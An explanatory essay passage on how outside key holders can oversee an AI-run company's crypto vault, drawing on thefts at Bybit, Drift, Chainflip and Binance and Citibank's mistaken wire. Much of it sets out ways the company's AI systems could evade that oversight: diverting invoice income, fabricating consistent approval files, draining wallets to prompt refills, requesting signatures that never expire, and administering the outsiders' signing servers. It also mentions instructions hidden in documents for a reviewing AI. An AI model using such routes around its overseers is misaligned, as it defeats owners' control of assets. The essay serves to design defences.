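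The total also has to cover every asset. AESP's budget check adds up one agent's spending in one asset over rolling daily, weekly and monthly periods, so a company with fifty agents and several tokens would need a further limit on their combined spending.

Limits on individual payments are even weaker. AgentWallex's sample policy allows payments of up to $100 each and ten payments an hour, so an agent could spend $24,000 a day if the policy didn't also set a daily limit of $1,000. A daily limit that resets at midnight lets an agent spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after. A rolling 24-hour limit prevents this.

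Two agents can also exceed a shared spending limit by accident. Suppose $10,000 remains for the day, and each agent asks to spend $6,000 at the same moment. If the policy engine checks both requests before recording either payment, it will approve $12,000. Tacl and colleagues avoid this by reserving the amount before anyone signs, so only $4,000 would be left for the second request.

A company that can pay only approved payees still needs a limit on its total payments. If 200 suppliers can each receive up to $10,000 a day, the company can pay out $2 million a day, and it may secretly own some of the suppliers.

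The amount that can leave before anyone reacts also depends on how often the outsiders check. At $500,000 a day, the company could move $15 million between monthly reviews, or $3.5 million between weekly ones. The holders can set a firmer limit by giving the wallets no access to the vault. They could put $10,000 in each wallet and require a quorum for every refill. The fifty agents could then spend $500,000 in total before an outsider had to approve more, no matter how often the outsiders checked.

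### Income that never reaches the vault

Divided keys limit who can move the coins and tokens at the addresses they control, and who can use any powers those addresses have over smart contracts. Banks, counterparties and the law have to provide the checks on everything else the company owns or can promise.

Income is probably the easiest thing to divert. If AI systems write the company's invoices, they can tell customers to pay into a new account. With sales of $2 million a month, that account would receive $20 million in ten months, as much as the vault holds, without anyone using the vault's keys.

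Creating a new crypto address requires no approval. Conventional finance is stricter because, as Gong notes, a software agent can't become a customer without going through account opening and identity checks. An employee could still open an account on the agent's behalf.

The company's owners can make diversion harder by writing the vault's address into customer contracts and requiring an outside holder to confirm any change to that address. If the company sells through a smart contract, the contract can send the money straight to the vault, provided the company can't change the destination. An auditor can then compare sales with the money that reached the vault. The comparison would show the outside holders that money was missing before they approved another refill, though it wouldn't recover what had been diverted.

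### Maker-checker approval at banks

Banks offer business customers a form of divided control called maker-checker approval. One user, the maker, enters a payment, and a second user, the checker, reviews and approves it. The bank's software won't accept both steps from the same login. Companies can often require more checkers for larger payments, or a second approval to add a payee.

The bank can tell two logins apart, but it may not know who is using them. If the company's AI systems can use both logins, or if one belongs to an employee who approves whatever they prepare, the second approval adds little. The outside law firm could give the second approval instead, using its own login on its own device. The firm would still have to understand what it was approving, which the approvers of Citibank's mistaken payment in 2020 did not.

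The company must also be unable to dismiss the law firm. Normally a company's directors can tell the bank who may approve payments, so they could have the bank replace the law firm with another checker. The owners could prevent this with an agreement among the company, the bank and the law firm that requires the law firm's consent to change who approves payments. Lenders already use similar agreements to control accounts that secure a loan.

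Breckenridge and colleagues report that some banks that can't tell authorized AI agents from rogue ones have begun to block agents altogether or let them only read account information. Gong expects that a bank might let agents prepare instructions but not sign them. None of these restrictions would stop an employee from entering a payment that the company's AI system asked for.

### Loans, contracts and assets that need no transfer

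A company can commit money before moving it. Suppose its AI systems agree to a $5 million supply contract. The agreement itself transfers no assets, so no outside key holder has to sign. But according to Gong, the legal person behind an agent remains responsible for what the agent does. If the contract is binding, the company owes the money, and the outside key holders may later have to choose between approving the payment and letting the company default.

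Loans raise a similar problem. On a blockchain, software can borrow from lending protocols without asking a bank, but as Alqithami explains, the borrower must first deposit assets worth more than the loan. An agent with $150,000 in its own wallet might borrow $100,000 this way. The loan can turn assets that are hard to sell into money the agent can spend, though it doesn't make the company richer. A conventional lender might lend against the company's reputation or its large reserves, and that loan would bring in new money outside the vault.

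The outside holders can't veto a contract or a loan with their keys. The owners can require a second signature for large commitments and tell major lenders and suppliers about the rule. Telling them helps because a court may hold a company to a deal if the other side reasonably believed the signer had authority. Lenders can also insist on paying the loan into the vault.

Prepaid computing is another exception. The outside holders might approve $1 million for cloud computing credits, but after the payment they have no say over what the company uses the credits to run. If the company can transfer the credits or have them refunded to another account, it can also use them to move money. The owners can ask the cloud provider to forbid transfers, send refunds only to the vault, and require an outsider's approval for unusually heavy use.

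A company's intellectual property may be worth more than everything in the vault, and an AI system with access to source code, designs or customer data can copy them without a payment or signature. Even small payments can carry information out, so Buterin advises limiting the number of transactions and the data attached to them. The main protection is restricting access to the files, because a court can order someone to stop using a secret but can't make them forget it. Patents are easier to protect because the company has to sign documents to sell or license them, and the owners can require an outside signature on those documents too.

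## Do key holders know what they are approving?

Outside key holders have time to review an AI-run company's largest payments, but the review protects the assets only if they understand what they are signing. At Bybit, Drift and Citibank, every required person gave a genuine approval without knowing what it would do, and the three organizations together sent out more than $2.6 billion by mistake.

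### One program to read, another to sign

A key holder usually deals with two programs. One, often a web page, displays a readable summary, such as "send 200 coins to this supplier". The other runs on the device that holds the key and signs whatever data it receives. For a Safe, that data is reduced to a hash that the key holder can't read, so they have to trust that the web page sent the device the same transaction it displayed. Approving a transaction whose real effect the signer can't read or check is called blind signing.

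A signature covers the transaction data, not the summary that key holders read. If three key holders read the same summary and sign without checking the data, the blockchain receives valid proof that three keys approved the transaction, even though the key holders agreed only to the summary. Raising the threshold to five doesn't help if the two additional key holders also rely on that summary.

### Bybit: an altered web page

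Bybit, a large crypto exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its ether in a Safe wallet that needed three signatures. On 21 February 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. Half an hour later the chief financial officer called Zhou and told him all the ether was gone, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. The loss of about $1.5 billion was the largest in crypto's history.

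The attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page that Safe's customers use. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), written for the security firm NCC Group, examines the altered code. The page worked normally until one of Bybit's signers went to sign. It then sent a different transaction to the signer's device and afterwards restored the original details, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. The three signatures authorized replacing the wallet's code with code that let the attackers take everything.

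Rivas and colleagues infer that the executives saw the intended transfer on the web page. It is less clear what they saw on their devices. Some devices can display a transaction's fields one by one. An ordinary transfer has a 0 in the "operation" field, while the attackers' transaction had a 1, for delegatecall, which lets another contract's code rewrite the wallet. Other devices can't display these fields, so their owners have to sign blind. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that Bybit's signers didn't check the full details on the hardware device.

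Even a careful signer might have accepted the 1 that indicated a delegatecall. Bybit had used delegatecall for a legitimate token transfer in January, and the attackers had given their function the same name as the standard token transfer function. Comparing hashes would have been more reliable. A signer could have entered the intended transfer's details on a separate computer, calculated the hash, and compared it with the one on the device. The two would have differed because the device was about to sign a different transaction.

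The signers had no easy way to tell where the tampering was. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised the signers' devices. In *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, the pseudonymous investigator samczsun recalls suspecting the same. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* later reported that the forensic firm Sygnia had traced the malicious code to Safe and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit.

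Safe's servers now reject a proposal if its signature doesn't match its details. This stops the exact trick used on Bybit. But Rivas and colleagues point out that attackers who control the page can also change what it displays, so signers still need a second source.

### Drift: signatures saved for later

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could approve an administrative action. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, recounts that the attackers spent months posing as a trading firm. They met Drift's staff at conferences, joined working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Eventually they got two council members to sign transactions that handed over control of the exchange.

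A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds. The attackers used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so they could collect signatures and use them later. Four Pillars, a research firm, dates their preparations to 23 March. Drift moved to a new multisignature arrangement on 27 March, but the attackers obtained signatures under the new arrangement too.

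On 1 April they used the signatures to become administrators. They listed a nearly worthless token as collateral, inflated its price, loosened the withdrawal limits and withdrew real assets against it. This took minutes, and Drift had no time lock that would have let it cancel the takeover.

Drift called this a "novel attack involving durable nonces" in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). The durable nonces kept the signatures from expiring, but two people still had to sign. BlockSec, writing before Drift had published a full account, attributes the signatures to phishing or misleading signing requests, so the exact wording the members saw isn't clear.

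If the software recognized Drift's program, decoding the request would probably have caught the problem, because the transaction changed who controlled the exchange. The members could also have asked each other why anyone needed a signature that never expired.

An AI-run company might ask for similar signatures for a reason that sounds sensible. For example, it could ask the law firm to sign a transfer from the vault in advance, in case the firm can't be reached in an emergency. The firm would then be approving a payment without knowing the circumstances in which the company would make it. A signature for a Safe also doesn't expire. The firm can't withdraw it, but the owners can cancel the payment by executing another transaction with the same serial number.

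### Citibank: three people and one misunderstanding

In 2020 Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them $894 million of its own money, all the principal Revlon still owed.

Furman (2021), the trial judge in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, explains how Citibank mistakenly wired out the principal of a loan. Five lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of another one. The easiest way to record this in Citibank's software was to enter the whole loan as repaid, but direct the principal to an internal "wash account". The software wired payments out by default, so to keep the principal inside the bank, an employee had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The employee who prepared the payment filled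 in only PRINCIPAL.

Citibank's "six-eye" rule required one person to enter the transaction, a second to check it, and a senior manager to give final approval. All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough, although the bank's manual listed two other fields as well. The manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

The software then warned that funds would leave the bank, without giving an amount, and asked whether to continue. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked yes. Within an hour, the first employee sent round screenshots that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million as paid. He noticed nothing wrong, because he thought the larger amount had gone to the wash account.

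The checker found the error the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits. The team first thought the software had malfunctioned. A similar comparison before the payment went out would have caught the mistake, because Revlon had sent only enough money to cover the interest. A fourth approver looking at the same screen might well have made the same mistake.

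Some lenders returned the money, but firms managing about $500 million of it refused. Furman ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it, because they had reasonably believed Revlon was repaying the loan early. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that judgment on 8 September 2022 and sent the case back to the trial court (*In Re*, 2022). The appeal judges held that the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't yet entitled to repayment. The loan had three years left, and investors were trading it at 20% to 30% of its face value.

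It took Citibank two years to get this ruling, but it knew who had its money and could sue them. That is rarely possible after a theft like Bybit's.

### When the company writes the whole file

The Bybit attackers had to break into a supplier to control what the signers saw. An AI-run company's own systems could control this without a break-in, because they would normally write the proposal, the explanation and the supporting records.

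Suppose the company asks the law firm to approve $400,000 for new computers. The company sends a purchase order, an invoice, a delivery note and a one-page summary, and the names and amounts all match. If the company's AI systems produced or handled all four documents, the match shows only that the systems were consistent. They may have invented the purchase, or made an honest mistake, such as misreading the supplier's account number and copying the wrong number into every document.

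Reading such a file does little to help the law firm catch a bad request. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad, and the company's systems can always produce matching documents. After an hour of reading, the chance that the request is bad is still 1 in 1,000. Suppose the firm instead phones the supplier, a check that would expose nine out of ten bad requests. If the supplier confirms the order, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

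The law firm's approval is therefore informed only as far as the firm has a source that the company's systems don't control. This could be the supplier, the carrier that delivered the computers, a statement sent directly by the bank, or the firm's own copy of the blockchain. Asking the company's AI systems more questions doesn't add such a source, however good the answers are. The firm could use its own AI system to read the file, but that system would work from the same documents. Someone could also hide instructions for it in those documents, much as an attacker did with the post that led to the Grok wallet theft.

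The company can also influence when a request looks normal. Before stealing about $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024, attackers repeatedly deposited and withdrew funds to run down the wallet that WazirX used for everyday payments, samczsun reports. Staff then had to refill it from the reserves, and the attackers tricked them into signing away control of the reserves instead. The wallet really did need a refill, so a request for one didn't seem suspicious.

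If an AI-run company's agents spend from small wallets, the company would control how quickly those wallets run out. So before approving a refill, the outside key holders should check where the money from the last refill went, as well as whether the wallet is empty.

### How well do people check?

Qin and Duan's *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) tested whether clearer explanations help people judge signing requests. In a preliminary survey of 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users, 78% looked at the amount and 71% at the recipient's address. About 64% mainly trusted familiar wallets and brands, while 32% relied on verifiable contract data. Someone with these habits would have had little reason to doubt Safe's page on the day of the Bybit theft.

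In the main experiment, 128 people with wallet experience each judged six simulated requests. Half saw an ordinary wallet screen. The others also saw a plain-language summary and a colour-coded risk rating. The average share of correct decisions rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. These are the percentages who signed each request:

| Request | Risk | Ordinary screen | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
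| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organization | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Swap tokens or move them between blockchains | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Let a contract spend an unlimited amount | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

The explanations made people more willing to sign safe requests and less willing to sign dangerous ones, so they did more than make people cautious in general. The exact figures are less certain, because Qin and Duan report 64 people in each group but the percentages in the table fit groups of 52 and 51.

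Even with a warning on the screen, 17.7% of people signed the phishing request. If each of the company vault's three outsiders approved a bad request at that rate, independently of the others, there would be a 44% chance that at least one of them approved it, and the company needs only one. At the rate for the ordinary screen, the chance would be 70%. A law firm with a day to check the request should do much better than people paid to complete a 16-minute online study.

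The experiment is only indirect evidence about an AI-run company, because AI systems hadn't prepared the requests and the explanations were meant to help the signer. In the vault, the party that wants the signature would write the explanation. One participant remarked that a wrong explanation "would be worse than no explanation", but Qin and Duan didn't test what happens when a clear, confident explanation is false.

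*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt how much it helps for an AI-run company's own agents to check each other's work before a request reaches an outsider. The researchers asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to balance catching cases against saving money. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight others.

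With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. These three differences accounted for most of the gap across the models. Each agent tended to stick to its own part, so none took responsibility for the whole program.

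Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it.

All the agents were Claude models, and none of them was approving payments. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the lack of checking explained less of them. Still, before relying on a review by ten of the company's agents, an outside holder should ask which of them traced the payment from the original order to the data that the device will sign.

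The outside holders could have the same problem, since each might assume that another has called the supplier. They can agree in advance who will make the call and have that person record the answer. The others should still check the transaction on their own devices.

### Hashes, decoding and simulation

Comparing hashes, as Bybit's signers could have done, is the best defence against a tampered web page. The law firm should compare the whole hash, because an attacker can search for a transaction whose hash has the same first few digits. The software that calculates the hash must not come from the company or from the service that displays the proposal.

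A matching hash shows that the device is about to sign the payment the firm entered, but not that the payment is a good idea. The hashes will also match if the firm enters a payment to a fake supplier.

Decoding translates the data into function names, addresses and amounts, so the firm can see whether a "payment" is really a change of administrator. But the names can mislead, as they did in the Bybit transaction. Ledger warns that a malicious contract can publish a deceptive description of its functions. Decoding can also be incomplete. Ethereum's format for readable messages can label the outer fields of a Safe transaction, but Rivas and colleagues explain that a wallet needs extra knowledge to decode an instruction packed inside one of them.

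Simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and reports what changes. It can reveal effects that the function names hide, but only if the software reports them. The transaction that Bybit's executives signed moved no coins. It replaced the wallet's code, and the attackers took the coins afterwards. A simulation that listed only balance changes would have shown nothing leaving the wallet, which could have reassured a signer looking only for losses, though one expecting a large transfer might have found it odd. The software also needs to report changes to the code, owners, threshold, modules and permissions.

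Simulation can cause false alarms too. Ledger points out that a legitimate transfer to another blockchain can look like a total loss, because the simulation shows the coins leaving but not arriving. The result may also be out of date by the time someone uses the signature. If the signature stays valid for a week, as some of Drift's could have, the contract may behave differently by the end of that week.

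A company can also prevent some mistakes by limiting what its wallet can do. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could only transfer ether and tokens, with no delegatecall. The executives could then still have approved a transfer to the wrong address, but not a replacement of the wallet's code. A guard on a Safe can impose a similar restriction. Such restrictions give the owners less flexibility.

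### Readable signing standards

*Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains that software wallets display readable fields for contracts they recognize, but users of new contracts often have to sign blind.

In May 2026 a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a shared solution, which Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, describes. It uses a format called ERC-7730, which Ledger started and which Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, specify in a draft standard. The process works like this:

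1. Someone, usually the contract's developer, writes a file that explains what each function does.
2. Independent reviewers check the file and publish statements that it is accurate.
3. Each wallet decides which reviewers to trust.
4. When a user is about to sign, the wallet combines the file with the transaction's data. It might display "Send 1,000 USDC" and the minimum amount the user will receive in return.

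The news outlet Bankless saw the launch as a sign that blind signing was nearing its end. That depends on how many developers write these files and on what wallets do when a file is missing. The contract the attackers used against Bybit was new, so it wouldn't have had a file from a trusted reviewer. The standard would have protected the executives only if their wallets had refused to sign without a file, or if the executives had treated the missing file as a reason to stop.

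The files are separate from the transactions they describe, so a careless or dishonest reviewer could approve a false description. Reviewers can withdraw their approval when they discover a malicious contract, but a contributor to *EIP-7730*, the standard's discussion thread, argues that wallets should also mark the contract as malicious, because otherwise it would look the same as a harmless contract that nobody has described yet.

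Even an accurate description covers only the transaction. A wallet can truthfully display "Send 400,000 USDC to Northfield Computers" when Northfield doesn't exist.

### Asking the counterparty

To find out whether a payment has a real purpose, the outside holder has to ask someone other than the company. The law firm could call the supplier and confirm the order, the amount and the receiving address. It should find the phone number itself, because a number on the invoice may reach whoever wrote it.

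The recipients of Citibank's money hadn't expected it, but Furman found that the real explanation didn't occur to them until Citibank asked for the money back, even though the amounts didn't match Citibank's own notices. One lender's notice had listed a payment of $29,544.59, and the lender received $3,411,436.99. A portfolio manager at Allstate, which managed some of the lenders' money, asked colleagues the next morning, "could this be a mistake?" but wrote minutes later that an error seemed very unlikely. A call to any of the lenders before the transfer would probably have revealed that nobody was expecting the principal.

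A counterparty can lie, though, and an AI-run company might secretly own the supplier or have an arrangement with it. Drift's staff had met people from the supposed trading firm several times, so meeting someone in person doesn't prove who they are. Crowell & Moring warn that operations like this use intermediaries whose invented careers can withstand background checks. For a new supplier, the law firm holding a key should also look for evidence that's harder to fake, such as older customers, official company records or the delivered goods.

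A phone call also can't show what the signing device is about to sign. For a large payment, the firm can calculate the hash from the address and amount the supplier confirmed by phone, instead of those in the company's request. If that hash matches the one on the device, the firm knows it is signing the payment the supplier expects.

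## When do separate keys fail together?

A threshold forces a thief to succeed several times only if each key has to be stolen or misused separately. The attackers at Bybit needed three signatures and got all of them by altering one web page. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event compromises several key holders at once because they share software, staff, premises or instructions. In late 2026, common-cause failures cost Chainflip, a small network, about $12.6 million and Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, about $6.3 billion.

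### How a shared weakness changes the odds

Suppose a thief has a probability p of stealing any particular key within a year, and each theft is independent of the others. The chance of stealing at least t of n keys is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = t to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n. For a 3-of-5 vault with p = 2%, the sum has three terms:

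- Exactly three keys: 10 · 0.02³ · 0.98² = 0.00768%
- Exactly four keys: 5 · 0.02⁴ · 0.98 = 0.00008%
- All five keys: 0.02⁵ = 0.0000003%

The total is about 0.0078%, or 1 in 13,000. A 1% chance of a single event that exposes all five keys, such as a flaw in software that every holder uses, would raise it to 1% + 99% × 0.0078%, or about 1.01%. That is about 130 times as high.

| Rule | Chance of theft, independent keys | Chance of theft with a 1% shared event |
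|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.38% | 1.38% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0078% | 1.01% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 1.00% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.0000003% | 1.00% |

Requiring a second signature greatly reduces the risk in both columns. Raising the threshold above three barely reduces the risk from the shared event, and it makes it easier to lock the vault by accident. Halving the chance of the shared event would cut the total risk for a 3-of-5 vault to 0.51%. So once a vault has a reasonable threshold, making the keys more independent helps more than requiring more signatures.

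Nobody can measure that 1% well, because these events are rare and each one is different. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number. If the shared event had a chance of only 0.1%, the total would still be about 14 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

A shared weakness matters even if it exposes too few keys to make a quorum. Suppose the 1% event exposes only two of the five keys. The thief then needs one of the other three, and the chance of getting at least one in the same year is 5.9%. This raises the total yearly chance of a thief getting a quorum from 0.0078% to about 0.067%, nearly nine times as high.

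These figures are for a thief who starts with no keys. The company, however, needs only one outsider's signature to use the vault, so independence among the outsiders can make that signature easier to get. Suppose each signing program has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the company could exploit. The company then has a 1% chance of getting the signature if all three outsiders use the same program, but about a 3% chance if each uses a different one.

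If the company holds no keys, it needs the keys of three of the five outsiders. Its chance of getting them is still 1% if the outsiders all use the same program, but falls to about 0.001% if they use five different ones. So the owners should first take keys away from the company, and then make sure the outsiders don't all depend on the same things.

### Chainflip: one flaw on many machines

Chainflip, a network for swapping coins between blockchains, kept its bitcoin and ether in vaults controlled by FROST threshold signatures. Operators called validators each held a key share on their own machines. The design calls for 150 validators, 100 of whom must take part in a signature. According to the formula, even if each validator had a 50% chance of losing its share in a given year, the chance of losing at least 100 shares would be about 1 in 37,000.

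On 21 November 2026 an attacker took nearly everything in both vaults. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the signatures were valid, but the network had never requested them and the attacker had made them elsewhere.

The day before, the attacker had registered as a candidate validator by putting up the minimum stake. The candidate never became an active validator, but active validators accept connections from candidates because a newcomer has to communicate with them before joining. Chainflip's investigation indicates that the attacker used these connections to exploit a flaw in a third-party networking library that the validators' software relied on. This let the attacker run code on validators' machines and copy the key shares stored there. Chainflip says it hasn't fully confirmed some of these steps.

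If this account is right, the mathematics of FROST worked as intended, since it protects a key only while fewer than t shares have leaked. The attacker still had to collect shares from many machines, but a method that worked on one validator would probably work on the next, so later shares may have been little harder to get than the first.

As one defence, the validators could run two independently written programs. If half of them used each, a flaw in one program would expose 75 shares, fewer than the 100 needed to sign. The programs would also need different networking libraries, because otherwise the flaw that Chainflip describes could have exposed all 150 shares.

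Chainflip's monitoring software posted a warning at 06:49 UTC, eight minutes after the first theft. The warning went to a channel that wasn't connected to the emergency alerts, because the monitor was still on trial and had produced false alarms. A team member raised the alarm at 07:41. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, a blog post that collects the timeline, calls this delay the most expensive part of the incident.

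A faster alert would have helped only if the team also had a much faster way to freeze the vault. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault at 07:11, 22 minutes after the first warning. Once the team knew about the theft, it took 72 minutes to change the key that the vault accepted. At that speed, even if an alert had reached the team at 06:49, the new key would have been in place at about 08:01, 50 minutes too late.

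The network had new keys by 08:22, but at 11:24 the attacker used the old key to take another 10.48 bitcoin that was still at the old address.

### Binance: one service that gave the orders

An exchange keeps some of its money in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet and pay customers automatically, without anyone reviewing each payment. Binance's main Ethereum hot wallet had made nearly 19 million outgoing payments by the time of the theft on 29 October 2026.

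Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. Instead, an attacker had apparently used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service and submit withdrawals through it. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarizes Binance's fuller report, which traces the intrusion back to June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer and several colleagues did at work. In September they used a fake job interview to infect a second engineer's computer.

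On 20 October the attackers used this second computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two colleagues who worked on wallets. One machine held a credential for installing programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later the attackers used that credential to run a malicious script against the exchange's wallet-signing service, as Constantin (2026) calls it in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. Binance's wallets then signed the transfers as if they were routine.

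The attackers needed access to several computers, but these weren't separate approvals, because each was only a step towards one service whose requests the wallets trusted. The AI tool made those steps easier by giving someone on one engineer's computer a way into the others. Binance hasn't said publicly what the tool was for or exactly what it could do, so it isn't clear whether the attackers tricked an AI model or misused the tool's access.

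FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese version of an early analysis by the security firm Blockaid, instead attributes the theft to a leaked copy of the main wallet's private key. The blockchain can't show which explanation is right, because the signatures would be valid either way. Binance's explanation is more credible for now, since Binance could examine its own machines and Blockaid was working from public transactions. But Binance is also describing its own failure. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance plans to invite independent experts to review the findings, with no date set.

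Binance's first statement and press accounts of its later report leave out who held the hot wallets' keys, whether the keys were in shares, how many holders had to take part, and whether any holder checked payments against its own rules. Binance's separate wallet app for consumers uses threshold signing, with a 2-of-3 rule according to The Block's *MPC Wallet*, but that doesn't show how the hot wallets' keys were controlled.

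The number of shares may not have mattered. If ten machines each hold a share and all sign whatever the same service sends them, an attacker who controls the service can get all ten approvals. Ten shares would protect better against someone copying a key, but that apparently isn't what happened here.

A holder with a simple rule of its own, such as refusing to sign once a wallet had paid out more than a set amount in an hour, might have limited the damage. The rule would have worked only if it ran on a machine that the attackers couldn't change with the same stolen credential.

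Binance wasn't the only exchange with this problem. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that Bitget had lost $387 million in the same way in September.

### Why did money keep leaving after withdrawals stopped?

Binance suspended withdrawals on the evening of the theft, but the last unauthorized transfer came at 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first. An Ethereum feature from May 2025 explains much of this.

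An ordinary Ethereum account normally carries out only the transactions signed with its key, one at a time. With the new feature, the key can also be used to sign a standing delegation, which makes the account run a particular program from then on. This is useful for things like combining ten payments into one transaction. In Donnelly's reconstruction, the attackers got Binance's main Ethereum wallet to sign a delegation to a program that accepted commands only from them. One call to that program then moved about $2.5 billion.

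Suspending withdrawals stops an exchange's systems from requesting new payments, but the attackers' program ran on the blockchain and no longer needed those systems or any further signature from the wallet. It could take whatever was in the wallet and whatever arrived later, and Donnelly reports that Binance's routine operations kept sending money there. A second account, which held a dollar token called USDC, accepted instructions only from the main wallet. Since the attackers controlled that wallet, they also moved about $823 million from the second account.

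A delegation lasts until the same key signs a replacement. Refreshing key shares wouldn't have ended it, because the key stays the same. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the authorizations, which slowed its response. (Token issuers and others froze part of the stolen money.)

If the company vault were an ordinary Ethereum account under threshold signing, a standing delegation signed once by three holders would work like a Safe module with no limits. The holders should therefore sign a delegation only if they have a specific reason and have read the program. They should also prepare a cancellation procedure in advance, because they won't have time to write one during a theft.

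### Ronin, Multichain and Humanity Protocol

In March 2022 thieves took about $620 million from Ronin, a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate community organization, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission. The thieves therefore got all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis. The company noticed six days later, when a customer couldn't withdraw money.

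Multichain, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, advertised that a network of separate computers signed its transfers jointly. In July 2023 more than $125 million left its wallets without authorization. The team then revealed that all the computers had been running under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, whom Chinese police had detained in May. It isn't clear who moved the money. Running every computer under one account exposed the assets and, because the rest of the team couldn't get into that account, left nobody able to run the service.

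Humanity Protocol, which offers digital identity checks, lost about $36 million in June 2026. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* attributes the loss to keys for a 3-of-6 wallet and a 3-of-5 wallet all being on one laptop. The attacker used the keys to approve a malicious change to the software that moves the project's tokens between blockchains. These details are less certain than those for Chainflip because the timeline's entry is short, relies on public reporting, and comes from a company that sells wallet-checking tools.

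These cases differ in what the keys had in common:

| What the keys shared | Case | Rule on paper | What one point of access reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Chainflip, 2026 | 100-of-150 | Enough key shares to sign for both vaults |
| Administrator | Ronin, 2022 | 5-of-9 | Four keys, plus a leftover permission to use a fifth |
| Administrator | Multichain, 2023 | Joint signing by separate computers | Every computer |
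| Place | Humanity Protocol, 2026 | 3-of-6 and 3-of-5 | A quorum for each wallet |
| Source of instructions | Bybit, 2025 | Three signatures | Three sincere approvals of a transaction nobody had read |
| Source of instructions | Binance, 2026 | Not disclosed | Automatic signatures on the attackers' requests |

The categories overlap, since keys on one laptop usually have one administrator too, but they need different remedies. Spreading Humanity Protocol's keys across several laptops in different offices would have helped a great deal. Chainflip's key shares were already on separate machines, and moving them to different countries would have made no difference.

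### When the company runs the machines

An AI-run company could acquire its outside holders' keys without stealing them. A law firm may not want to run a signing server, so suppose the company offers to host one for each of its three outside holders for free, with backups and automatic updates. The contracts still state that each outsider controls its own key, and the blockchain still shows five keys and a threshold of three.

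In practice, whoever administers the servers could copy the outsiders' keys or change the programs that decide when to use them. If the company's AI systems do that work, they control all five keys. Multichain had the same arrangement, with its chief executive in the role of the AI systems. This is dangerous even if the AI systems don't intend theft. An intruder who took them over would get the same access, and an AI system that misunderstood its instructions could use that access to "fix" a server that kept refusing payments.

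Hardware security modules wouldn't solve this if the company administered them, so the outsiders need their own machines and their own administrators.

Smaller favours can have the same effect. The company might provide the app on which the outsiders approve payments, manage the law firm's laptops remotely, or let the outsiders log in through company accounts. Each would let the company change what an outsider sees or approve payments in the outsider's name. The Binance theft is a warning about AI assistants. If the law firm uses the company's assistant to help read payment requests, and the assistant can control the firm's computers, the firm's key is only as safe as the company's systems.

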